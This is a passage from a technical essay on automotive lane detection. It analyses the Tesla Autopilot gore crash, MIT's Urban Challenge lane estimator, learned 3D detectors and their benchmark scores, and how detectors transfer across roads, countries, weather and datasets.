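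The clearest sign of trouble was that, for about 1.5 seconds, the system identified no lines as the boundaries of its own lane. It then detected the two wide lines that bounded the gore. The one on the right was presumably the left boundary of the lane the car had just left. If so, the line was real and high confidence in detecting it was justified, but the system was wrong to treat the space beside it as a lane.

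Other evidence could have raised doubts. The lines of a gore diverge, so a check on lane width might have rejected them, depending on how much of the gore was in view. The vehicle ahead disappeared from the system's path just after the lane lines did, which could have suggested that the Tesla had left its lane. The cruise control instead treated the space as open road and accelerated. A map could have shown the exit, but according to the Post, a Tesla engineer testified that Autopilot was "not map based".

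The data also allow a rough estimate of what a warning could have achieved, if we assume that a driver takes the average 2.72 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², hard braking on a dry road. A warning 5.9 seconds before impact would have let the car stop more than 40 metres before the barrier. A warning at 3.9 seconds would have been too late to prevent the crash but would have cut the impact speed from 114 km/h to about 70. An attentive driver could also have steered back into the lane.

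### Why the driver did not respond

Huang received warnings about keeping his hands off the wheel, but none about the lane. Wagman (2020), in *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*, reports two visual warnings and one audible warning during the almost 19 minutes that Autopilot had been on continuously. The system had detected no steering torque for 34.4% of that time. The broadcaster KQED, citing the NTSB's preliminary report, adds that the car detected Huang's hands for 34 seconds of the final minute. An engineer quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel* observed that the car gave no alert as it drove into the barrier.

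Phone records showed that a game was open during the journey. According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that Autopilot steered into the gore because of system limitations and that the driver did not respond. The NTSB attributes the lack of response to distraction, probably by the game, and to overreliance on Autopilot. It also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement contributed to the crash.

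The crash cushion was a separate problem. An earlier collision had damaged it, the California Highway Patrol had not reported the damage, and the state transport department was slow to repair such equipment. The NTSB found that the unrepaired damage made the driver's injuries more severe. Fresh paint might have prevented the wrong turn, but it would not have fixed the cushion or the driver's inattention.

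Huang had earlier told family members that the car often steered towards the same barrier. The NTSB reviewed 15 days of data and found a similar event on 27 February, when Autopilot steered towards the gore and a correction followed two seconds later. The Post reports that Huang's lawyers, using Tesla's data, counted eleven swerves at a similar location over several months. The car corrected seven itself, and Huang had to intervene in the other four. A manufacturer could use repeated corrections like these to identify places where the system should warn early or refuse to steer.

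In *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, CIEHF, the British professional institute for ergonomics, disputes part of the NTSB's analysis. It prefers "inattention" to "distraction" because, with the car steering, driving was no longer the primary task from which Huang could be distracted. It also rejects the finding that familiarity with the car played no part, because experience with a system that usually works can lead drivers to trust it too much. That seems plausible, although Huang also had unusually direct experience of this particular fault. The institute adds that familiar alarms come to seem less urgent, which is another reason not to rely on repeated hands-on-wheel alerts.

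Tesla later changed its software to recognise faded lines better and to alert drivers sooner if their hands were off the wheel and the car had no valid lane line. Wagman gives the new limits for visual hands-off alerts as 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph. A car at 90 mph travels 400 metres in 10 seconds, so the immediate audible warning for a lost lane matters more. The Post reports that the updates did not make Autopilot disengage in such cases, and that investigators could not determine whether they would have prevented the crash.

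### Later investigations

NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* calls steering-wheel monitoring, the usual way to check that drivers are engaged, inadequate. It also notes that partial automation and driver monitoring have no performance standards. Since an earlier crash in Williston, Florida, the board has recommended safeguards that stop drivers from using these systems outside the conditions they were designed for.

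More recent NTSB cases mostly involve other perception problems. NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* covers two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which partially automated cars hit stopped vehicles. In the Philadelphia case, the board also examined the driver's alcohol impairment, the limits of driver monitoring and the lack of federal rules for recording data. These crashes show that drivers still fail to catch automation errors, but they aren't evidence about lane markings.

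On 19 June 2026 in Katy, Texas, a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged continued straight where the street ended at a junction and hit a house, killing an occupant. NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), states that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a 30 mph street. The board has not yet determined the cause, so the crash can't be counted as a failure of lane perception.

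## Systems that assume less: more sensors and learned models

A warning about a failed assumption still leaves the car without a lane to follow. Designers can remove the assumption itself, either by adding sensors that measure what the system used to assume or by training a network on roads where the assumption is false. MIT added sensors to its car for the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles held by the US military's research agency in Victorville, California.

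### MIT's car: eighteen sensors and a rough map

The car, a Land Rover LR3, carried five cameras and thirteen lidars, which measure distance with laser light. The main lidar had 64 lasers and measured a million points a second. *Finding multiple lanes in urban road networks with vision and lidar* (Huang, Moore and colleagues, 2009) reports that the car completed a 90 km course in traffic at up to 40 km/h and never left or entered a lane unintentionally.

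Earlier lane-keeping systems needed a person to put the car into a lane first. MIT's software assumed nothing about the car's position or direction relative to the road, so it also worked at junctions and when leaving a car park. It estimated all nearby lanes and stored each one as a chain of points about 2 metres apart, instead of fitting a single curve to the whole road. Its lidars could also detect kerbs from sudden changes in height, so it didn't depend entirely on painted markings.

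The extra sensors also helped the program reject false lines. A guard rail or the trim on a parked car can resemble paint, so the program ignored any part of the image where the lidars had found an obstacle. It also calculated the sun's position from the date, the time and the car's location, then discarded lines that pointed towards the sun, since these were probably lens flare.

To find the lanes, the program scored each place on the road as a possible lane centre. It raised the score 1.83 metres to either side of each piece of paint and lowered it on the paint itself. Kerbs could only lower a score, because the kerb detector sometimes reported kerbs that didn't exist. The program then fitted short parabolas to the places with the highest scores.

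The method still assumed a known lane width, since the 1.83-metre figure is half the width of a 3.66-metre lane. Huang and colleagues point out that 88% of federally managed lanes in the United States are 3.05 to 3.66 metres wide, but most lanes on the course were 4 to 5 metres wide. In a 5-metre lane, the centres estimated from the two lines are 1.34 metres apart, each 0.67 metres from the true centre. As a result, the estimate tended to lock on to one line.

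The car still assumed that the road was flat, although it used inertial sensors to correct for its own tilt. It also used a map, a file from the organisers that listed the lanes and gave GPS coordinates for points along them. The program took the number of lanes from this file but used it only as a rough guide to their shape, because a straight line between two points could run through trees or houses.

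The lane estimate was off by an average of 57 centimetres just ahead of the car and 70 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres. Where the system was confident, the average error was 40 centimetres. The car was 2 metres wide, so these errors left some room in a 4-metre lane. In a 3.5-metre lane, an error of 57 centimetres would leave only 18 centimetres on one side.

The sensors gave a confident estimate at least 1 metre ahead for 65% of the distance, and more than 20 metres ahead for only about a quarter of it. The program filled the gaps using earlier estimates and the map. At 10 metres ahead, the complete system was only 10 centimetres more accurate on average than the map alone. The sensors helped much more on sharp bends, and where the radius was 20 metres, confident estimates improved on the map by almost 1 metre. The race is therefore good evidence for combining sensors with a rough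 map, but weaker evidence for using sensors alone.

Several failures came from the assumptions that remained. The program couldn't form a stable estimate on a 1.6 km stretch of highway, where the lane was too wide for the voting rule and most of the road ran uphill, which made the projection onto flat ground inaccurate. It also failed in strong tree shadows and where paint was faint or missing. In almost all these cases, though, it reported no confidence in its estimate.

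### Loosening the lane width

Huang (2010), a member of the MIT team, later tested how much the width assumption had hurt performance. *Lane Estimation for Autonomous Vehicles using Vision and LIDAR* describes a new method that accepted any lane from 2.74 to 7.01 metres wide. The test compared it with the voting method on the same recordings, using one camera and the main lidar, without the map.

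| | Urban Challenge roads | Cambridge, Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes between 3.0 and 3.7 m wide | 33% | 94% |
| Distance with some lane estimate ahead, fixed width | 31% | 46% |
| Distance with some lane estimate ahead, loose limits | 74% | 63% |

The new method was also clearly more accurate on the Urban Challenge roads. In Cambridge, where the fixed width was nearly always about right, the two methods were almost equally accurate. Assuming the width therefore improved accuracy little or not at all, even where the assumption was true.

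It did prevent one kind of mistake. On four-lane roads, the new method sometimes missed the dashed line between two lanes and reported them as one lane. Two 3.3-metre lanes total 6.6 metres, which is within the loose limits. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lane width, because the new method also rejected false features better, and Huang credits that for much of the improvement in coverage.

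### How a network turns an image into lanes

A learned detector replaces hand-written rules with filters whose values come from training. The image passes through many layers of these filters. The first layers typically respond to edges and colours, and later ones combine these responses into larger patterns. The layers produce a coarse grid of features. In *HSDF-Lane* (Boo, Joung and colleagues, 2026), a detector from the Korean university KAIST, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels and contains 1,024 numbers. The last part of the network converts the features into lanes.

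During training, a program compares the lanes the network predicts with labels, usually lines that people have drawn on the images. It changes the filters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over many thousands of images. No engineer has to specify that paint is brighter than asphalt. If a kerb or a row of parked cars helps predict the labels, the network can use that too.

The designer still has to choose how the network describes a lane, and each format brings its own assumptions:

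| Output | Description of a lane | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel labels | Each pixel is lane or background | Rules applied afterwards can tell which pixels belong together |
| Preset anchor lines | One of a set of stored lines, plus offsets | New lanes resemble the stored shapes |
| Polynomial | A few coefficients | The line is smooth, without very sharp bends |
| Three-dimensional points | Sideways position and height at fixed distances ahead | The line leads away from the car and passes each distance once |
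| Vector map | Chains of points, sometimes with connections between lanes | The road consists of the types of element in the labels |

Pixel labels restrict the shape of the road least, but a steering program can't use them directly. Another step has to group the pixels into lines and bridge the gaps, which brings back continuity rules like those in GOLD. Anchor lines avoid much of that work, but according to *Monocular 3D Lane Detection via Structure Uncertainty-Aware Network with Curve-Point Queries*, their shapes depend on the data the designers chose them from.

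The same work makes its first estimate with polynomials. All the lines in an image share four curvature parameters and differ only in their offsets and end points. This suits parallel lines, but at an exit one line curves away while the others continue, so the shared shape cannot fit them all. YARF had the same problem when it placed every line at a fixed distance from one arc. The newer network can correct this error more easily because it then estimates separate points for each line.

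Fixed distances ahead are a reasonable choice on a motorway, but at a junction the crossing road runs sideways and may have many points at the same distance. A vector map can represent this road and the connections between lanes. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, consider such maps easier for planning software to use, but warn that labels for the connections are costly to produce. The network also has to put the points in the right order and keep the map consistent from one image to the next.

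Training labels can bring back an assumption that the sensors had removed. *Pandar128 dataset for lane line detection* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) describes recordings of German roads made with a 128-beam lidar, which measures the height of the road and works in the dark. But the annotators marked only visible painted lines, so a network trained on these labels learns to find paint. Of the 29 one-minute recordings, 24 come from motorways and only three include road works.

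Dataset builders may also remove difficult cases before training begins. Dong, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RETR*, traced lane lines in camera images and used lidar to place them in three dimensions. They removed sections that were highly ambiguous, severely hidden or impossible to locate reliably. This makes the remaining labels more accurate, but some of the worst paint is missing from both the training and test data, so the scores probably overstate how well every detector performs.

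### Finding the height of the road

Earlier detectors projected the image onto flat ground and then looked for lanes. *HSDF-Lane* estimates the height of the road first. It divides the area from 3 to 103 metres ahead into cells half a metre across and tests several possible road heights for each cell. Each height corresponds to a different place in the image, and the network uses the features there to estimate how far that height is above or below the road surface. It combines these estimates into a single height for the cell, then uses the features that match that height to find the lanes.

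In the earlier example, a 2% climb raises the road by 0.4 metres at the 40-metre point. With the same camera, that point appears 22.5 pixels below the horizon, but a program that assumes flat ground looks for it 32.5 pixels below. The program therefore fills its 40-metre cell with a piece of road only 32 metres away. A network that allows for a height of 0.4 metres can use the right pixels.

The network can't get that height from geometry alone, because a single image is ambiguous. It has to rely on patterns from its training, perhaps including how wide lanes usually are and how vehicles look at different distances. A widening lane could therefore still mislead it. The system may still assume a lane width, but in millions of filter values instead of a setting that an engineer can read.

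The network also needs correct heights to learn from. *HeightLane* (2024) produced them by combining lidar scans from a whole drive into one surface and filling the gaps by interpolation. *HSDF-Lane* uses the same heights. When it was trained without them on a smaller set of 300 scenes, its average height error rose from 0.16 to 0.51 metres and its lane detection got worse.

With them, the best version has an average height error of 0.15 metres on the full dataset. In the 40-metre example, underestimating the height by that much would put the point at about 47 metres, compared with 58 metres if the program ignored the climb. The search covers only slopes within 5 degrees of the car's plane, so a very steep ramp could fall outside it.

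Calibration still matters because the program must map each point in space to the correct pixel. In this example, half a degree of unmodelled pitch moves every point by almost 9 pixels, nearly as much as the 2% climb does.

### Scores on hills and bends

Researchers usually report an F-score, which combines the share of detected lanes that are real with the share of real lanes that the network detects. *HeightLane* directly tests the flat-road assumption. The network scored 57.1% with features from one flat plane, and 62.7% when it could also use planes that sloped up and down by 5 degrees. These scores cover all the roads in the test, so the gain on hills alone might be larger.

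Giving the network the true heights from lidar raised the score only to 64.2%, so most of the remaining errors must have causes other than height, such as hidden or faint lines.

Dong and colleagues give separate scores for hills and bends. They trained several detectors in the same way on recordings from real roads:

| Detector | Treatment of the ground | Straight roads | Bends | Hills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
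| PersFormer | Starts from a flat-road projection | 51.5% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| LATR | One plane, adjusted to each image | 70.7% | 67.2% | 61.9% |
| RETR | Built on LATR, with an extra sensor | 75.8% | 76.0% | 71.7% |

PersFormer scores 17 points lower on hills than on straight roads, and LATR about 9 points lower. This gap is consistent with the flat-road projection causing errors, although the two networks also differ in other ways. Bends make much less difference, perhaps because none of these networks has to fit the whole road with one simple curve.

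RETR adds an event camera, which works across a much wider range of light than an ordinary camera because each pixel records changes in brightness as they happen. In overexposed scenes, RETR scored 59.6% and LATR scored 49.0%. Low sun and tunnel exits were already a problem for VaMP and ARGO, and overexposure is still the hardest condition in this test.

On OpenLane, a larger public dataset, the best version of *HSDF-Lane* scores 66.9% overall, 74.2% on bends and 58.2% on hills. RETR scores 66.7%, 73.1% and 60.0%, but it uses simulated event data.

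The test includes neighbouring lanes and lines up to 100 metres away, where a miss may not affect steering, so these figures don't mean that a car would lose its lane a third of the time. But the test also accepts a line if at least 75% of its points are within 1.5 metres of the true position. A car with 0.85 metres to spare on each side could therefore cross the line while following a lane estimate that counts as correct. *HSDF-Lane* has an average sideways error of about 0.2 metres on the lines it matches. That figure is more relevant to steering, but it excludes the lines the system missed.

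Beránek and colleagues propose a stricter measure that accepts a point only if it is within 0.2 metres of the true line. To judge whether a detector is good enough to steer by, developers should prefer such a limit and also count how many consecutive images contain an error. Missing one image in 25 hardly matters if the misses are scattered, but missing 25 in a row leaves the car without a detected lane for a second.

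### Predicting the path instead of the lane

A network can also skip detecting the lane and directly output the path the car should follow. ALVINN did a simple version of this by outputting a steering angle. A modern system may take images from several cameras and predict a series of positions for the car over the next few seconds. In the simplest form of training, the label is the path a human driver took.

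The best argument for this approach is that a sensible path can exist where there is no lane. People drive on dirt roads every day, but MIT's car had no visual lane estimate on one because it relied mainly on paint. Drivers also leave the middle of the lane to pass a parked truck or give a cyclist more room. A system that starts from a lane estimate needs several more rules to produce that behaviour, whereas a network can learn it from examples.

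Labels also take much less work to produce. An hour of driving at 25 images a second produces 90,000 images, and the car's movement supplies the path label for nearly all of them. Nobody has to draw lines or decide whether a worn marking still counts. However, the labels include the driver's bad habits and, as with ALVINN, too few examples of recovering from a mistake.

It is harder to find out what a learned network relies on. Suppose 98 of every 100 training images show clear painted markings. A network that follows the paint will do well on those 98, so its average error can be low even if it fails on the other two. It has then learned a structured-road assumption that nobody chose or documented.

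An engineer can check a lane detector by comparing the line it reports with the real one. Beránek and colleagues split their detector into separate steps so that they can tell whether an error came from classifying the points, grouping them or fitting the line. A path predictor has no intermediate results to check unless its designers add them. Some networks, including openpilot's, output lane lines as well as a path, but a correct lane line doesn't prove that the path depends on it.

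Changing the input is a more convincing test. An engineer could move the painted line half a metre sideways in a recorded image and leave everything else in place. If the predicted path also moves by half a metre, the network is following the paint. Removing the line would show whether the network can use the kerb or the edge of the asphalt instead. Edited images may differ from the images the network was trained on, so the test is worth repeating on a real road before and after resurfacing.

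Systems of this kind are already on the road. Since 2024, Tesla has described the city-driving part of Full Self-Driving as a single network trained on video clips. Wang and colleagues observed that it doesn't keep rigidly to the centre of the lane. This fits the claim that learned driving is more flexible, but doesn't show how often the system fails where lane markings are missing.

A system can work on more roads and still need painted lines. Rivian's hands-free system, for example, still required clearly marked lines after the company expanded it to more roads. A stated requirement like this is more useful to a buyer or regulator than knowing that a product uses a neural network. A manufacturer that says its system doesn't need paint should be able to provide separate failure rates for marked and unmarked roads.

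### What it costs to assume less

Extra sensors don't always bring a proportionate benefit. In Huang's tests in Cambridge, adding a second forward camera with a narrower view cut the median error at 25 metres from 54 to 28 centimetres. The program also had a lane estimate ahead for 68% of the distance, up from 63%. Adding two sideways-facing cameras didn't significantly improve accuracy and sometimes made it worse, because the program found more false lanes in parking spaces. These cameras also slowed the processing, so the program could estimate the lane more than 15 metres ahead slightly less often.

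With learned height estimation, only the vehicles that collect training data need lidar. Once trained, *HSDF-Lane* needs only one calibrated camera. If 50 vehicles collect data for a million cars, even an expensive lidar adds very little to the price of each car. RETR, by contrast, would need the event camera on every car.

Lane detection now takes far more computation. One early step in *HSDF-Lane* reduces 1,024 numbers to 256 at each of up to 124,800 points in space. Done directly, this takes about 33 billion multiplications per image, or 250,000 times as many operations as GOLD's pattern test. The layers that extract image features need roughly as many again.

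At 25 images a second, the two steps need about 1.6 trillion multiplications a second. Manufacturers rate current processors for automated driving at hundreds of trillions of operations a second, so the two steps would use at most a few per cent of such a chip's rated capacity. Real programs don't reach the rated speed, and the chip has many other tasks, but in a car that already has such a chip, limited computing power is no longer a strong reason to assume a flat road. It may still be a good reason in a cheap add-on camera that only warns the driver.

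Training needs more powerful hardware than driving does, but the hardware required varies widely. Boo and colleagues used two Nvidia H200 data-centre processors. Beránek and colleagues trained their simpler lidar detector on a consumer graphics chip with 8 gigabytes of memory. Their detector covers only the nearest 40 metres, which may be enough for steering but gives little warning at motorway speed.

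Data is a larger expense. OpenLane contains 200,000 images and 880,000 lane labels. At one minute per image, labelling it would take a person more than 3,300 hours, whereas GOLD needed no labels. Computer-generated images are cheaper but can make a model seem more accurate than it is. The basic version of *HSDF-Lane* scores 98.8% on ordinary synthetic scenes and 66.3% on OpenLane's real roads.

Replacing fixed assumptions with a learned model may add more to validation than to any other part of the work. When a program assumes a 3.6-metre lane, an engineer can calculate its error in a 5-metre lane before anyone drives there. Developers can't calculate a neural network's error this way, so they have to test it on a sample of the roads where it will be used. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once every 1,000 km, they need about 3,000 km without a failure. If they want the same confidence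 for each combination of marked or unmarked road, day or night, and dry or wet weather, they need eight such tests, or about 24,000 km. Retraining the network may change its behaviour in any of these conditions, and then much of the testing has to be repeated.

So the old assumptions still save money, mainly on data and testing rather than processor time. A designer can also use an expected lane width without fixing it. Huang's results suggest letting the system measure the lane and treating an unusual width as a reason to look for a missed line. If the system reports a 6.6-metre lane on a four-lane road, it is more likely to have missed the line between two lanes than to have found one wide lane.

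## Moving a system to another country or kind of road

Engineers build every lane detector for some set of roads, even if they never write down which. Transfer means using the detector on other roads. A transfer test runs the unchanged system on those roads and counts how often the lane estimate is wrong, and how often it is wrong without any warning.

Silent failures, the errors a system doesn't report, can increase much faster than total errors. Suppose a system makes 20 errors per 1,000 km at home and reports 18 of them. On the new roads it makes 60 and reports 30. Total errors have tripled, but silent failures have risen from 2 to 30, and an accuracy score reflects only the increase in total errors.

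*LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a detector finds no lanes, it may have missed them or there may be none to find. This makes an empty result hard to score, so testers should record separately whether each stretch of road has markings.

### One change at a time

Foreign roads usually differ from familiar ones in several ways at once, so one overall score doesn't show what went wrong. These comparisons help to separate the causes:

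| What changes | A comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Paint | The same road before and after repainting |
| Lane width | Straight, level lanes of different widths with similar paint |
| Curvature | Bends of different radius with the same paint and width, at one speed |
| Surface | Either side of a resurfacing joint, on the same day |
| Weather | The same route, dry and then wet or snowy |
| Camera position | A car and a truck on the same road at the same time |
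| Traffic rules | The driving decision when the lane positions are known to be right |

Without such comparisons, the results can be misleading. Wu and colleagues trained the detector CLRNet on clear-weather recordings from OpenLane. Its F-score was 61% on other clear recordings, 47% in rain and 63% in fog. Fog doesn't help a camera, so the foggy recordings probably came from easier roads.

A second version, trained on residential streets, scored 60% there, 60% on highways and 41% on urban streets. All the labels came from the same dataset, which makes this a cleaner test than most. But the experiment didn't include a detector trained on urban streets, so some of the 19-point drop may be because urban streets are harder.

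### Differences in width, paint and rules

Moving a system off main roads can matter more than moving it to another country. According to *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025), one common type of German rural road has a standard lane width of 3.50 metres. A program that assumes 3.6 metres and detects only one line would misplace the lane's centre by 5 centimetres there. The narrowest lane that Chaudhary measured by hand on Dutch provincial roads was 2.73 metres wide, and the error there would be over 40 centimetres.

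Lane markings also vary in ways that a width setting doesn't cover. Some roads mark lanes with Botts' dots, domed white discs about 10 centimetres across. *Method and system for universal lane boundary detection*, on Google Patents, explains that detectors that rely on a continuous stripe fail on these dots because the signal has too many gaps. GOLD would presumably have the same problem, because it links touching pixels into chains.

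The number of missing dashes the patented program can tolerate depends on the road's dash pattern. The program scans the road from about 6 to 20 metres ahead, and if it finds no line for about 30 metres of travel, it stops tracking and searches a wider area. On a road with 3-metre dashes and 9-metre gaps, two worn-away dashes in a row leave 33 metres without paint. Because the program scans about 14 metres at a time, it finds no line for only about 19 metres of travel and keeps tracking. With 6-metre dashes and 12-metre gaps, the same damage leaves 48 metres unpainted, so the program finds no line for about 34 metres and stops tracking.

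The same road marking can also mean different things in different places. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks*, recorded a freight route through four Canadian provinces. For a solid yellow line on the left, their program retrieved rules against crossing or passing in Quebec and New Brunswick. In Nova Scotia it retrieved a passage about the left edge of a divided highway. A car that drifts over a no-passing line may meet oncoming traffic, while one that drifts over the left edge of a divided highway may meet a median.

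Road works make colour even harder to interpret. In Germany, yellow lines at road works replace the white ones, a rule that VaMP lacked. That rule would often be wrong on the Canadian route, where solid and double yellow lines make up 30% of all labelled lines and most are presumably permanent.

Some transfer tests omit the difference that matters to a buyer. *Less is More* (2025) describes training a driving model on data from Boston and Singapore and testing it on data from Delft and Oxford. Traffic keeps right in Boston and Delft and left in Singapore and Oxford, so the training data already included both sides. The test can show whether the model transfers to new cities, but not whether it transfers to an unfamiliar side of the road.

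### Roads with no paint or no asphalt

A system that relies on painted lane markings can't use unmarked or unpaved roads, and how much this matters depends on whether a planner measures the network by length or by traffic. Suppose 30% of a country's road length is unpaved but carries 2% of its traffic. A lane keeping system would still work for most commuting, but not on a large part of the route of a delivery van that has to reach every farm. The unpaved share also understates the problem, because many paved roads have no lane lines.

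Public datasets contain little evidence about such roads. *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and Bringmann, 2025) reviews 20 of them. KITTI Road has a category for unmarked urban streets, but the whole dataset contains only 579 images, and its labels outline the road area instead of lanes. Of the eleven real-road datasets whose location the review gives, ten come from the United States, China or South Korea, and the other is a set of 116 images from southern France.

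### Training on one set of roads and testing on another

Jiang and colleagues compared two detectors on their Canadian road data and on TuSimple, a dataset of American highways in good weather. CLRerNet learns all its filters from the lane images, while their own detector uses a large pretrained image network and keeps that network's filters fixed.

| Trained on | Tested on | CLRerNet | Detector with fixed filters |
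|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | 96.17% | 95.13% |
| United States | Canada | 65.00% | 82.81% |
| Canada | Canada | 86.78% | 92.44% |
| Canada | United States | 52.77% | 75.19% |

CLRerNet loses 31 points when it moves north to Canada. But even the version trained in Canada scores only 86.78% there, so about 9 of those points reflect a harder test and about 22 reflect the move. The other detector loses about 10 points to the move, but it processes only 1.59 images a second, so a truck at 100 km/h travels more than 17 metres between results. That is fast enough for spoken advice every ten seconds, which is what Jiang and colleagues built it for, but too slow for steering.

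A system can lose performance even when it moves to an easier road. *Multi-level Domain Adaptation for Lane Detection* (2022) treats TuSimple as simple and CULane, recorded in Beijing, as difficult. TuSimple was also easier for locally trained detectors in the Canadian experiment, yet both detectors lost more performance when moved to TuSimple than when moved the other way.

Earlier tests trained detectors on CULane and ran them on TuSimple. In *Focus on Local* (2021), the detector SCNN scored 0.29%. It missed every line but had a false-positive rate below 1%, so it must have reported almost nothing. PINet scored 36.31%, and nearly half of the lines it reported were false. PINet's failure may be more dangerous despite its higher score, because a lane keeping system can easily detect an empty result and return control to the driver. The best result in *RCLane* (2022) was 87.24%, with about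 22% of reported lines false.

In *Adapt, But Don't Forget* (Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues, 2025), CLRerNet trained on CULane scored 81.2% on that dataset but 65.0% on CurveLanes. Curvature may explain part of this drop. Bends appear in 90% of CurveLanes images, while *ElasticLaneNet* (2023) reports that curves make up about 2% of CULane.

On airport taxiways the same detector scored 0.0%. It had learned to look for lines on the left and right of the image, and a taxiway has one line in the middle. A country road with a centre line and no edge lines could cause a milder version of this error. *DiffusionLane* (2025) reports that a detector transfers better when it starts its search from random lines, and attributes this to the starting lines not being learned from one set of roads.

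### When the labels change too

A detector can lose points in a transfer test without making a mistake, because datasets label lanes differently. CULane labels at most four lines in an image. According to *Spatial As Deep* (2017), which introduced the dataset, the labels include lines that are worn away or hidden by vehicles, but leave out lanes beyond a barrier. OpenLane labels every visible line, up to 24 in one image. SDLane, from South Korea, labels lane lines across junctions, where CULane has none.

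Suppose a detector trained under OpenLane's rules correctly finds six lines, but the new dataset labels only four of them. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 67%, which gives an F-score of 80%. The 20-point loss comes entirely from the difference in labelling rules. Wu and colleagues initially planned to test across datasets but gave up because the labels differed too much.

Labels can also be inconsistent within one dataset. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, found TuSimple labels that don't follow the paint and a CULane image in which three lines divide a single lane. In VIL-100, 175 images have no labels although the lines are clearly visible. A detector may learn the labelling habits of its training dataset and score well on that dataset, then appear to get worse on one labelled differently.

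A quick check is to relabel a few hundred images of the new roads under the old rules and score the system on them again. If most of the drop in score disappears, the labels caused it. The team can also score only the two boundaries of the car's own lane, which matter most for steering and leave less room for disagreement over what to label.

### Snow on the same roads

In simulation, researchers can change the weather and keep everything else the same. SnowyLane contains 80,000 simulated images of German-style rural roads, a quarter in summer and the rest under three depths of snow. SCNN scored 0.92 out of 1 in summer. The baseline version, apparently trained without snow, scored 0.04 when snow covered the road completely. After training on snow, SCNN scored 0.75 on roads with roadside posts and 0.85 on roads without them.

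Those scores count points within 5 pixels of the true line in the image, but Gamerdinger and colleagues also counted points within 10 centimetres of it on the ground. In light snow, training raised SCNN's image score from 0.56 to 0.92 while its ground score fell from 0.47 to 0.06. A fault in the conversion to three dimensions might explain this. Until somebody finds the cause, I would not treat the higher image score as evidence that the detector is fit to steer by.

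An alternative method detects roadside posts instead of painted markings. On these German roads, the posts stand 0.50 metres outside the edge line. The method fits a smooth curve through them, shifts it inwards by that distance to locate the edge line, and uses the lane width to place the remaining lines. With a camera-based post detector, it had a ground score of 0.73 in the deepest snow, compared with 0.28 for SCNN.

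This replaces one structured-road assumption with two others, about post position and lane width. If another country puts its posts a metre from the line, the program will place both the edge line and the lane's centre half a metre too far towards the verge. Nothing would look wrong, because the posts would still be there and the curve would still be smooth.

### A picture of a road across the road

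Learned driving systems can also depend on regularities unrelated to lane standards. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven driving models in the CARLA simulator on 200 routes with an average length of 219 metres. The routes form 100 pairs that share the same location and traffic, but one route in each pair has an unfamiliar change, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian or a construction site without its usual sign. The pairs cover 17 kinds of change.

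The models' average success rate fell from 63% on the familiar routes to 48% on the changed ones, and their relative declines averaged 22.8%. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's exact data still succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them were solvable.

In one scenario, a wall blocks the road, and in four out of five cases it carries a full-size picture of a road. The car should stop and wait. The four strongest models scored around 100 on the matching clear road, but all scored 0 with the wall. One of them, SimLingo, steered along the road in the picture and identified a vehicle in it. TransFuser++ failed too, although it also has lidar, which measures a flat obstacle whatever picture is on it.

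The models also failed at a wall that shows only bricks, so the picture can't be the whole explanation. PlanT 2.0 failed too, although it receives object positions directly and has no camera image to misread. The models' training included obstacles to drive around but none that blocked the whole road. They seem to have learned to keep following the lane but not to wait.

PlanT's score at construction sites also dropped, from 100 to 0, when the cones were removed and only the large warning sign remained. The models performed much better when they had to brake for something unfamiliar ahead, and best when they only had to ignore a harmless object.

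The pairs are more useful than the average drop for judging transfer, because they show that a driving system can pass every familiar test while relying on a cue its designers never chose. But each pair keeps the same road, so Fail2Drive doesn't test a change in lane width, curvature or national markings. It also doesn't show how often real cars would meet such scenes or fail in them. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the results carry over directly to real roads.

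### Changing a setting or retraining

A program with explicit assumptions has settings that engineers can change for a new country. One described on Google Patents searches by default for lines 3.6 metres apart, uses 7.5 centimetres as a typical minimum marking width, and requires a contrast of 15 grey levels by day and 18 at night. An engineer can look up the new country's marking widths and change that setting in minutes. But the settings cover only differences that someone foresaw, and no design manual gives the right contrast for pale concrete.

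Retraining can adapt a system to differences nobody listed, and it doesn't always need much data. With 3,500 labelled taxiway images, Khan and colleagues raised their detector's taxiway score from 0.0% to 94.8%, but its score on CULane fell from 81.2% to 3.1%. Retraining on CurveLanes lowered the CULane score less, to 68.7%. A carmaker that retrained its system for one country and sent the update to every car could make the system worse where it already worked.

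Khan and colleagues avoid this by keeping the old network and adding a separate branch for each new kind of road. A classifier picks the branch for each image, with at least 99.6% accuracy on the three datasets. However, it would assign even a fourth kind of road to the nearest existing branch, unless the designers added a limit on how different an image may be.

Jiang and colleagues extended their detector to recognize markings for high-occupancy lanes without retraining it. The detector identifies a line's type by comparing its features with stored examples, so they added examples of the new markings from two video clips. In the test, it found all such lines, and 91.5% of those it reported were correct.

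Before paying for labels, a team can estimate where the detector performs poorly. LanePerf predicts the F-score from the image and the detector's output, with an average error of 11.7 points. That error is more than half of the 19-point fall between residential and urban streets, so I would use LanePerf to decide which recordings to label first, but not to approve a system for a new country.

### From 3.6-metre lanes to 2.8-metre lanes

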